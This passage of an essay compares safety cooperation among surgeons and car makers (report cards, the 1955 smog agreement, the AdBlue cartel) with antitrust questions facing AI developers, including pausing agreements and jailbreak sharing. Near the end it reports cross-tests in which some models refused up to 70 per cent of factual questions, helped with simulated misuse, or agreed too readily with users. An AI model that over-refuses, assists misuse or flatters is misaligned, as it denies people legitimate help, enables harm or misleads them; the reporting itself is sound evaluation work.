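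To measure the effect on patients, Dranove and his co-authors studied elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons could not select this group, since hospitals have little choice about whom to admit in an emergency. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, and classed patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack as sicker.

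Report cards increased the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 per cent, but only healthier patients received the extra operations. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment that widens the artery from inside. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in another. Healthier patients gained little from their extra operations, so Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

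They then repeated the analysis using only patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done. Leaving out the people who never had the operation made report cards appear to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point.

Peterson and colleagues had found no sign that New Yorkers were losing access to surgery. Fewer of them were going to other states for a bypass, and elderly heart attack patients in New York had become more likely to have one. But these results are compatible with the later findings, because a rise in total operations can hide a shift away from the sickest patients.

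The estimate of harm is uncertain because it covers at most the first four years of the report cards, and other changes in the two states could have affected the results. Sicker patients also became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), finds modest improvements from public reporting overall, but calls avoidance of high-risk patients the most consistently documented unintended consequence.

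A better measure can reduce the problem. Some authorities now leave out patients whose hearts are failing so badly that their organs lack blood, and according to the review, surgeons there have become less reluctant to treat high-risk cases. Dranove and his co-authors suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, rather than everyone who has a particular operation, so that a hospital can't improve its figures just by withholding surgery. AI developers ranked on public scorecards could be similarly tempted to report only the tests on which their models do well.

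### Private lessons and public rankings

Both arrangements depended on outcome data. Without it, surgeons in northern New England could not have known which differences between hospitals mattered, and New York could not have ranked its hospitals by results. A record of procedures would have been less useful, since staff can be mistaken about what they do. Dartmouth's staff believed they had a process that visitors could not find.

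The main difference was how a bad result affected the surgeon. In northern New England, it led to questions from colleagues, and a surgeon had little to gain from turning away a sick patient. The expected death rate of the group's patients rose over the following decades, so there is no obvious sign that its surgeons avoided difficult cases. But that figure, too, covers only patients who had surgery, not those who were turned away.

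Confidentiality also kept patients in northern New England from finding out whether their surgeon's death rate was closer to 2 per cent or 9 per cent. Knowing about a problem privately does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, as the nuclear industry's secret grading of Peach Bottom showed. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, concerns about deaths among children having heart surgery went unaddressed for years. The public inquiry afterwards called for the release of individual surgeons' results, according to Leivaditis and colleagues.

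Private cooperation may also need outside pressure to start. The northern New England surgeons began pooling their data only because the government had published figures they considered unfair. Once they started, limited competition probably helped. The group had only five hospitals at first, and mountains separated Dartmouth from the other four.

Sipkoff reports that Chassin thought the method had almost no chance of working in New York, which he said had "too many institutions, too many egos, and too much competition".

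## Car makers who cooperated on pollution control

Competition authorities have accused car makers of cooperating too closely on pollution control, so that none of them would have to compete on it. In an American case and a European one, engineers from rival companies met for years to share what they knew about cleaning exhaust. The American companies settled without a trial, while the European ones admitted taking part in a cartel.

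### The smog agreement

In 1951 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit produced smog in a test chamber by shining ultraviolet light on petrol vapour and other gases, which pointed to cars as a main cause of the haze over Los Angeles. The car makers gave the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99 per cent of American vehicles. In 1955 they signed an agreement with these main terms:

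- Each company let the others use its pollution-control patents without paying royalties.
- The companies exchanged technical data through a joint committee.
- If one company licensed an outside inventor's device, the others could license it at the same royalty.

Each company also agreed not to publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless the others consented, according to the judge's ruling in later lawsuits over the agreement (Real, 1973, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*).

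Car makers had a reasonable case for working together. A Chrysler vice president said in 1955 that companies could solve a problem like this sooner by sharing knowledge and dividing the work. Free patents also meant that a device one company invented could go into every car.

But sharing everything reduced the reward for being first. Most buyers would not pay for a device that did not make a car faster or better looking, so a company that led on pollution could expect little more than good publicity and some orders from public bodies. Under the agreement, the company had to give its rivals the device and wait for their consent before announcing it.

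A company that won approval for its own pollution device would also bring its rivals closer to having to install one, because a 1959 California law required such devices on all new cars within a year of the state approving any two. According to The Pop History Dig, a Los Angeles pollution official named S. Smith Griswold complained in 1964 that the agreement had guaranteed that no manufacturer would "break ranks".

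### Waiting for one another

The most detailed allegations come from a confidential Justice Department memorandum that recommended criminal charges. A congressman published it in the Congressional Record (1971). It is a prosecutor's argument that no court tested, but it quotes at length from the companies' papers and grand jury testimony.

According to the memorandum, the companies agreed not to compete for publicity, to announce any solution together and to install devices only on a common date. The association's patent manager, William Scherer, testified that no company had adopted a device on its own. He said a common date could hurry companies that were not ready. When the questioner suggested that it could also make the ready ones wait, he replied that "it works both ways". In principle, the agreement could have sped up some companies and delayed others. The memorandum's examples are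 mostly of delay, but a prosecutor would naturally choose those.

The clearest example is a valve for the crankcase, the lower part of the engine. Unburned gases leak into the crankcase, and at the time they made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. In 1959 engineers at General Motors found that a type of valve already used on military vehicles could send these gases back into the engine to burn. TIME put the cost to the buyer at $5 to $10. The companies then introduced it in stages:

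- **1961 models:** All the companies fitted the valve to cars sold in California.
- **1962 models:** Two smaller companies, Studebaker-Packard and American Motors, were willing to fit it nationwide. A Ford engineer saw no technical obstacle, and General Motors' Chevrolet division could have done it but "would not willingly do so". No company made it standard nationwide.
- **1963 models:** All the companies fitted it nationwide, after a senator had threatened legislation.

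On this account, two companies held back a cheap improvement for a year because their larger rivals did not want it. General Motors could also have used the valve to get ahead, since the 1955 agreement did not cover crankcase devices, but the companies extended the agreement to include these devices.

Exhaust controls followed a similar pattern until one company broke with the others. Chrysler had developed engine adjustments that reduced exhaust pollution, perhaps as early as 1960. In 1961 a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont asked a Chrysler engineer why Chrysler did not seek California's approval for them. The engineer answered that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler if it did. In 1964 Chrysler nevertheless supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars with the adjustments. The other companies resented this, but the following year Ford offered the county cars with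 its own exhaust device. The county's orders were a small part of the market, but they were enough to make two rivals compete on clean exhaust.

In March 1964 the association announced that its members aimed to meet California's exhaust standard with their 1967 models. To the public this was a promise to improve, but an internal memorandum from the day before had described the aim as "holding the line" until 1967. The memorandum also expressed hope that outside firms might withdraw the devices they had submitted for California's approval. The firms did not withdraw them, and under that pressure General Motors and Ford announced later in 1964 that they could meet the standard on 1966 models.

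### A settlement without a verdict

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest companies, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution control. They denied it, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. The case ended that October with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. It contained no finding or admission that the companies had broken the law.

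The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that the companies would not have settled if they had to admit liability. An admission would have helped the states and cities that wanted to sue them for triple damages. The grand jury had finished its 18-month investigation without an indictment. The lack of an indictment is only weak evidence in the companies' favour, because senior officials hesitated to seek criminal charges and the jury's foreman thought it would have indicted if asked, according to The Pop History Dig.

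Judge Real dismissed more than 30 related lawsuits in 1973. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing pollution-control devices, but held that antitrust law could not make them fit new equipment to old cars, because its purpose is to protect competition and not to clean the air. He also held that the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal in itself.

Both sides could cite his ruling. The plaintiffs had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay in developing devices. But they also said that the manufacturers had been "competing like crazy" since the decree. If so, ending the agreement may have helped, although Congress had also ordered much stricter emission limits in 1970.

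The original decree banned sharing confidential information about emission controls and presenting a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was less restrictive. It expressly permitted lawful joint research but still barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing a device. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement.

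### The size of a tank

The European case concerned the tank of fluid that diesel cars carry to clean their exhaust. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's health. A common way to remove these gases is to spray a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it helps turn them into nitrogen and water. The more of the gases a car removes, the more AdBlue it uses.

Car makers wanted a tank to last from one annual service to the next, so that drivers would not have to refill it themselves. This limits how much fluid the car can use:

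average use of AdBlue = tank size ÷ distance between refills

A 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres allows an average of 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. At 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, the car would need a 24-litre tank or a refill after about 10,700 kilometres. Fixing both the tank size and the distance therefore limits how much the car can clean its exhaust, however good the rest of the system is.

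Larger tanks cost more and took up luggage space. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimate that each extra litre cost the manufacturer €42. They calculate that the average tank held 16 litres, 13 fewer than cars needed to meet the legal limit on the road. Closing that gap would have cost about €550 a car, and buyers would have paid €231 to keep the luggage space. Managers in charge of the chassis preferred small tanks partly because they left room for golf bags.

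Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances between refills from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). They also exchanged their assumptions about how much AdBlue an average car would use, which were sensitive because they helped show how thoroughly each company planned to clean its exhaust.

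Suppose BMW had not known its rivals' plans. Daimler might have fitted a 24-litre tank and advertised a car cleaner than the law required. BMW would then have risked losing customers who cared about pollution, and regulators might have asked why its cars couldn't do the same. BMW could have fitted a larger tank as a precaution. Once each company knew the others would not go further, none needed that precaution.

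According to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021), the Commission said the companies had in this way removed "the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum. They assured one another that it was safe to do no more than the law required, which is the opposite of what players in the assurance game need to know, that it is safe to be careful.

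The Commission fined BMW about €373 million and Volkswagen about €502 million, a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. *The car emission cleaning cartel*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, reports that Volkswagen's fine was 45 per cent lower because it cooperated. Every company also received a 10 per cent reduction for settling and a 20 per cent reduction because the case was novel, as the Commission had never before prohibited a cartel solely for limiting technical development.

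This is firmer evidence than the American case, because all the companies acknowledged their part. But the Commission treated the agreement as unlawful by its nature, so it did not have to prove how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. It also dropped a second accusation, about filters for petrol cars, because it had too little evidence.

### The cost of small tanks

The Commission did not have to prove that the cartel had an effect, but Alé-Chilet and colleagues tried to estimate it. They first used the tanks chosen by companies outside the cartel to infer the penalty a manufacturer expected for breaking the emission limit. They then calculated which tanks every manufacturer would have chosen without the cartel.

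In this calculation, the whole industry would have met the limit without the cartel. In a second scenario, companies would have broken it anyway, and the cartel only made their tanks even smaller. Across all the scenarios, the harm from extra pollution exceeded the savings to manufacturers and buyers by €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion, and even the lowest estimate is well above the total fine.

The study also explains why companies might prefer to break a rule together:

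- Regulators who cannot easily tell how much AdBlue an engine needs may compare its tank with those of similar cars. If all the tanks are small, none looks suspicious.
- A competitor that is also breaking the rule has less reason to report it.
- Blame is spread across several companies, and a government may hesitate to punish a large part of an important industry.

The first of these resembles shielding, except that the weak performers only need to keep others in the group from looking much better than they do, instead of having to look like strong performers themselves.

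These results depend on a model of what would have happened without the cartel. The researchers also found no evidence that the three companies explicitly agreed to break the emission limit. Tank sizes across the industry ranged from 8 to 38 litres, so there was no single agreed size. But the companies allegedly knew that small tanks would not hold enough fluid. An internal report in 2011 warned that the new limit would increase AdBlue consumption by 50 per cent.

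### Floors and ceilings

On the day of the Commission's decision, its competition department also sent the companies a letter about eight other ways they had cooperated. The department saw no reason to investigate any of them further. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision, but it is unusually specific about what competitors may do together.

| What the companies did together | Why the department did not object |
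|---|---|
| Developed software to control the AdBlue dose | Each company supplied its own data for each model, and the shared software did not appear to make cleaning less effective |
| Focused their joint work on liquid AdBlue systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit any car, which saved money without any apparent effect on cleaning |
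| Wrote common specifications for parts | These set minimum quality requirements, and each company could demand more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one fluid that suited every car |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Buyers did not seem to choose cars by their warnings, and a common system could help people who changed cars |
| Discussed a refilling network | They needed one to sell the cars, and shared the data on expected demand only in anonymised, aggregated form |
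| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | They were trying to influence legislation, and could not use the position to coordinate their conduct in the market |

The reasons in the table suggest a distinction between floors and ceilings, although the letter does not use those words. A floor is a common minimum that any company is free to exceed. A ceiling limits how much better any company will do, through an explicit rule or an assurance that rivals will not go further. The specifications for parts were a floor because a company could still order a more durable pump, while the coordination on tanks and refills created a ceiling.

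Some common standards are neither floors nor ceilings. Two cars can have the same filler neck even if one cleans its exhaust much more thoroughly. A practical test is whether a company can keep to the agreement and still do better on what the public cares about. An agreement among AI developers to run at least a certain set of safety tests would be a floor, while an agreement that nobody spend more than a month on testing would be a ceiling.

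The cartel and the plans for a refilling network also involved different information about AdBlue consumption. Planning a network requires only the total demand. If three companies expect to need 60 million litres in total, one that needs 20 million can work out that the other two need 40 million between them, but not which of them uses more per car. In the cartel, however, the companies revealed their assumptions to one another.

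The American case shows that an agreement worded as a minimum standard can also act as a limit. The 1967 target committed every company to meeting California's standard by a certain date. If the Justice Department's memorandum is right, the companies treated that date as the earliest any of them should act. It therefore also matters how members treat a company that goes further. In 1961, Chrysler's engineer expected his company to suffer for going further.

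Sharing patents is harder to classify. It did not cap standards, because the American companies were still free to invent better devices, but it made inventing them less profitable. Once a device existed, free licences could get it into every car sooner. Whether such an agreement raises standards depends partly on whether the main obstacle is inventing solutions or adopting them. For the crankcase valve, the obstacle was adoption, because the companies needed permission to install it before their competitors did. The technology was decades old, and the memorandum argues that the companies had no significant patents to share.

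### Agreeing to exceed the law

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the federal government planned to require. According to The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020), the Trump administration wanted to freeze national standards at their 2021 level through 2026. Bloomberg News' *U.S. closes antitrust probe of automakers over emissions deal* (2020) adds that the administration called the agreement a "PR stunt".

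JURIST's *DOJ investigating automakers over California emissions agreement* (2019) reported in September that the Justice Department had opened an antitrust investigation. BMW and Volkswagen faced questions in the United States about an agreement to exceed legal standards, while they were accused in Europe of agreeing not to exceed them.

The American investigation had some basis in principle. Each company could make its own promise to California, but PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials wanted to know whether the four had first agreed on the outlines of the deal among themselves. Cleaner cars can cost more, and if competitors jointly decide how clean their cars will be, customers may lose the option of a cheaper one. An agreed minimum standard can therefore restrict competition too, even when it reduces pollution. In this case, however, a public regulator had negotiated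 the terms.

The timing also raised suspicions about the government's motives. *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Against Automakers That Sided With California* (Davenport, 2020) described the investigation as one of several "seemingly retributive" actions against California.

On 7 February 2020 the department told the four companies that it had closed the investigation without taking any action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the department had found no violation of antitrust law. But the department issued no statement, so other companies could not tell whether it would have objected if the four had settled the terms among themselves before approaching California.

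## What rival AI developers may tell each other, and what they do tell

Competition law discourages AI developers from asking rivals about their business, including how carefully they test their models. Lawyers call it information exchange when competitors share commercially relevant information, directly or through a third party such as a trade association. An exchange can be illegal even if the companies never agree to act together.

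### Publishing the price of concrete

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority tried to lower concrete prices by publishing what individual firms charged, but prices rose (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*). Sellers of ready-mixed concrete gave large confidential discounts on their list prices, and the authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. It collected invoice prices for two common grades from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's figures about once a quarter, some three months after the sales.

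The published prices rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. The change was largest around Aarhus in Denmark, where four plants raised their prices by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July, after the authority released its first figures in early April. Their prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around the average, but they ended up within 2 to 4 per cent of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

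Albaek and his co-authors considered two other explanations:

- **Demand:** Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994. But plants had plenty of room to produce more. In 1987, when production was over 50 per cent higher than in 1994, they had used only about 41 per cent of their capacity.
- **Costs:** Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement, the most important ingredient, became cheaper.

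Neither explanation fits well, so publication is the most likely cause. But the authority would not release prices from before 1994, and the researchers had none from regions where it published nothing. They could not rule out that prices were partly recovering from an unusual low.

The differences between regions support this conclusion. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were so far apart that they may hardly have competed in the first place. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after noticing that actual prices were moving closer to list prices only because they were rising.

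Publication probably helped the sellers by letting them catch one another giving discounts. They were in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, with high prices in place of high safety. Rivals may never discover a secret discount, but the Danish figures showed discounts after about three months, soon enough for rivals to respond.

Quick detection could therefore help AI developers trust one another's caution, but it also helps companies keep prices high. Whether the public gains when rivals compete less depends on how they were competing. Concrete firms had competed by cutting prices, so their customers lost out when that competition weakened. AI developers may compete partly by testing less and releasing sooner, and the public could gain if they did less of that. But they also compete on price and reliability, and less competition there would hurt their customers.

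### What makes an exchange suspect

An exchange is more suspect the more it helps one company predict what another will do next. Five features matter most:

- The information is recent. Last week's price is a good guide to next week's, while a price from five years ago is not.
- It identifies individual companies instead of giving a total or an average.
- It concerns future conduct, such as a planned price or product launch.
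- The market has few companies, so each can keep track of all the others.
- Customers can't see the information, so it helps sellers coordinate without helping buyers shop around.

The Danish figures were public and described past sales, but it seems to have been enough that they were recent, named individual plants and covered markets with few sellers.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as unlawful by their nature, whatever their effects. The Commission treated the AdBlue cartel the same way. Planned prices are the standard example, and the guidelines also list future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Even a one-way disclosure can break the rules. If a company hears a rival's plans and does not object, the authorities can presume that it used them.

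The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this strict approach in July 2024. Portuguese banks had for years told one another the interest margins they planned to charge on loans, and the national competition authority had fined them a total of €225 million. The authority had not shown that borrowers paid more, but the Court ruled that sharing such plans can be unlawful by its nature, even without a wider agreement between the banks.

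The same rules could cover a developer's plans for its safeguards. If a developer tells a rival that its next model will refuse fewer questions about chemistry, it is sharing information about a safety practice. But customers also care about refusals, and the rival now has time to match the change before the launch.

American law has similar aims but fewer written rules than it used to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can bring cases, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

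Companies used to have official guidance on how to stay out of trouble. Under the federal agencies' policy for health care, for example, hospitals could safely take part in a survey of prices or wages if:

- a third party ran the survey;
- the data was more than three months old;
- each statistic combined figures from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total.

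Broader guidelines, issued in 2000, covered cooperation between competitors in any industry. They included "safety zones" for groups with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, and for joint research that faced at least three independent rival efforts.

The FTC and the Justice Department have withdrawn both the health care policy and the general guidelines, the latter in December 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In early 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

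Restoring the old safety zones would probably not help the leading AI developers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes bringing back the 20 per cent limit and adding a 25 per cent limit for joint research. A group that included most of the frontier companies would almost certainly exceed both.

### A jailbreak, a test and a release date

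Developers' legal risk depends on what they share. If a developer finds a jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards) that works on most companies' models, it can send its rivals a description with little legal risk, because fixing the flaw does not stop anyone from competing. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks courts would probably uphold most technical cooperation of this kind.

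The danger is sharing details that the recipients don't need. If a developer reporting a jailbreak mentions that it also works on a model due out in March, the developer reveals a launch date without making the flaw easier to fix.

Suppose the developers agree to run the same minimum set of tests for biological weapons risks before every release. The agreement sets a floor, because any company can test more. American law also makes some allowance for setting standards. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

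The agreement would be riskier if the developers also promised to withhold any model that failed, because they would be agreeing to restrict output. It would also be riskier if the largest companies chose tests that only they could afford, because the standard could then keep smaller rivals out of the market.

A shared release date carries the most legal risk. If three developers agree not to launch before June, their customers wait longer and none of the three can win business by launching earlier. American courts would probably treat this as a restriction of output. In Europe, merely telling a rival a confidential launch date could be unlawful.

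The developers might have a good reason to wait, such as a newly discovered danger. Felstead considers this case using *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers stop working on similar models when one model fails a safety test. The proposal has four versions.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
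| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any party's model fails | Considerable, and courts may condemn it without weighing its benefits |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Still significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | Developers pause because a law or regulation requires it | None |

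Voluntary pausing is legally the safest of these options for companies acting without the government, but it gives them the least assurance about what the others will do. A contract could give developers the confidence they need in the assurance game, but it would also make the arrangement legally dangerous.

### The slowdown lawsuit

An antitrust lawsuit filed in September 2026 may help clarify when voluntary pausing becomes an agreement. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and saying the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed his proposals the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company did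 not think it needed to wait for an exemption.

Six days after the essay appeared, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four developers. They claim that the developers illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

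The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They oppose an agreement to slow down together. American courts do not find a conspiracy merely because companies watch and follow one another, so the plaintiffs must show that these public statements amounted to a commitment.

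If they succeed, executives may stop saying publicly that they would slow down if their rivals did. Developers would then lose one of their few ways of learning whether they are in an assurance game.

### The case for an exemption

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation is probably already legal, but that companies may avoid it anyway. An investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong, and a developer under commercial pressure may decide that joint safety work is not worth the trouble. In 2024, Anthropic told the US government that it wanted clearer rules on what companies could do together. This request is some evidence that the law deters cooperation, though companies that want more freedom have a reason to make it anyway.

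Felstead's preferred model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under this law, companies may exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another prevent, investigate or reduce them, without violating antitrust law. They still may not fix prices, divide markets or exchange plans for future competition.

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, which would cover information and assistance "relating to a frontier model risk". The federal agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would clearly protect the jailbreak report and probably protect joint testing. It might not protect an agreement on a shared release date, because a promise to wait is neither information nor assistance.

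Felstead suggests amending the 1993 act on joint research to allow developers to agree to pause. The act currently does not protect agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Under the amendment, a pause would have to respond to a specific danger, have a time limit, and follow a transparent process that others could review.

One weakness of the cybersecurity law as a precedent is that its protection is temporary. Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress then revived it for only a few months at a time, which left companies unsure how long the protection would last. AI developers might hesitate to rely on an exemption that could also lapse.

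Official guidance would be easier to obtain than a new law. The federal antitrust agencies issued a policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and Felstead proposes that they do the same for AI safety. Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, a procedure called a business review. But neither option prevents customers from suing, and a new administration can reverse the government's position.

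### The case against one

In September 2026, FTC chairman Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). New regulations could keep challengers out of the market, and an exemption could let the established companies stop competing with one another. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, but others in the government seem to agree. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

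Critics of large technology companies have reached a similar conclusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

A 1978 Supreme Court decision also provides a legal argument against limiting competition for the sake of safety. The case concerned an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would do cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to weigh this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make exceptions.

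An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that enforcers should not balance competition against other goals. But the ruling also supports Felstead's concern, because if courts will not consider whether a pause makes people safer, developers can't count on the rule of reason to protect it.

The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether AI developers needed an exemption to slow down together. Most opposed one, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition, as the Justice Department accused the American car makers of doing. Another preferred regulation, and thought the leading developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber did not name the experts, so readers can't tell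 whether any of them work for companies with a stake in the answer.

Developers may also not need an antitrust exemption for much of this work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A senior American official says in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations are a problem.

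An American exemption would not settle the matter, because the same developers also sell their models in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they have nobody there to ask for a similar waiver.

These objections are strongest against an exemption for slowing down. They are weaker against one for technical warnings, which do little to protect established companies from competition. But technical warnings also have the least need for an exemption, since the leading developers already exchange them without one.

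### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share certain information about AI risks. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

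- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, or ways of corrupting the data that a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission. Members can share details of the attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

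The exchange is voluntary and, at least at first, for members only. It leaves out SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, so some of the companies whose safeguards matter most do not receive the warnings.

The members also agreed to limits on what they may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. For instance, a company may use a rival's report to block an attack, but not to plan a product.

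These limits work better for some kinds of information than others. Members can fix a jailbreak without learning much about one another's plans. But a report that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in software also reveals progress, and in Ding's model such news can make a rival speed up. A rule about permitted uses doesn't change what the rival knows, although showing the report only to security staff may help.

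Most of the information AI developers share with rivals is about dangers, so it reveals little about how careful each company is. Sharing it can help weaker developers learn, particularly when a fix also makes their product more reliable. But it puts much less pressure on them than nuclear operators faced at their annual meeting, where every chief executive heard everyone's grade.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum declared the exchange a success. Its *Progress Update* reported that the members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on handling biology and computer security requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety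 and security improvements across member firms".

The Forum described none of those improvements in enough detail for an outsider to check. Its reports omit how many warnings members exchanged, which members sent them, how quickly they arrived and how often the recipients fixed the problem. The exchange may have brought every member closer to the best practice, but the reports are also consistent with two companies supplying nearly all the warnings while the others benefited and contributed little, or with a careless member using the agreement to look responsible.

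The Forum has good reasons to keep the details secret, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But at the end of each year it could report how many warnings members had exchanged in total and how long they typically took to fix a flaw, without exposing any company. If at least five members contributed and none supplied more than a quarter of the data, these figures could meet the standards that the health care policy used to set.

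The Forum also wants to keep this exchange separate from reporting incidents to the government. It argues that companies will share less if participating brings regulatory duties. The nuclear industry made a similar argument for confidential inspections, but its inspectors told the federal regulator about serious problems at particular plants. The Forum has announced no equivalent arrangement for a member that ignores a warning.

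### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The public learned much more in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

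OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some jailbreaks. In one test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. This meant they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, but it also made them less useful.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. Most models from both companies sometimes agreed too readily with the user.

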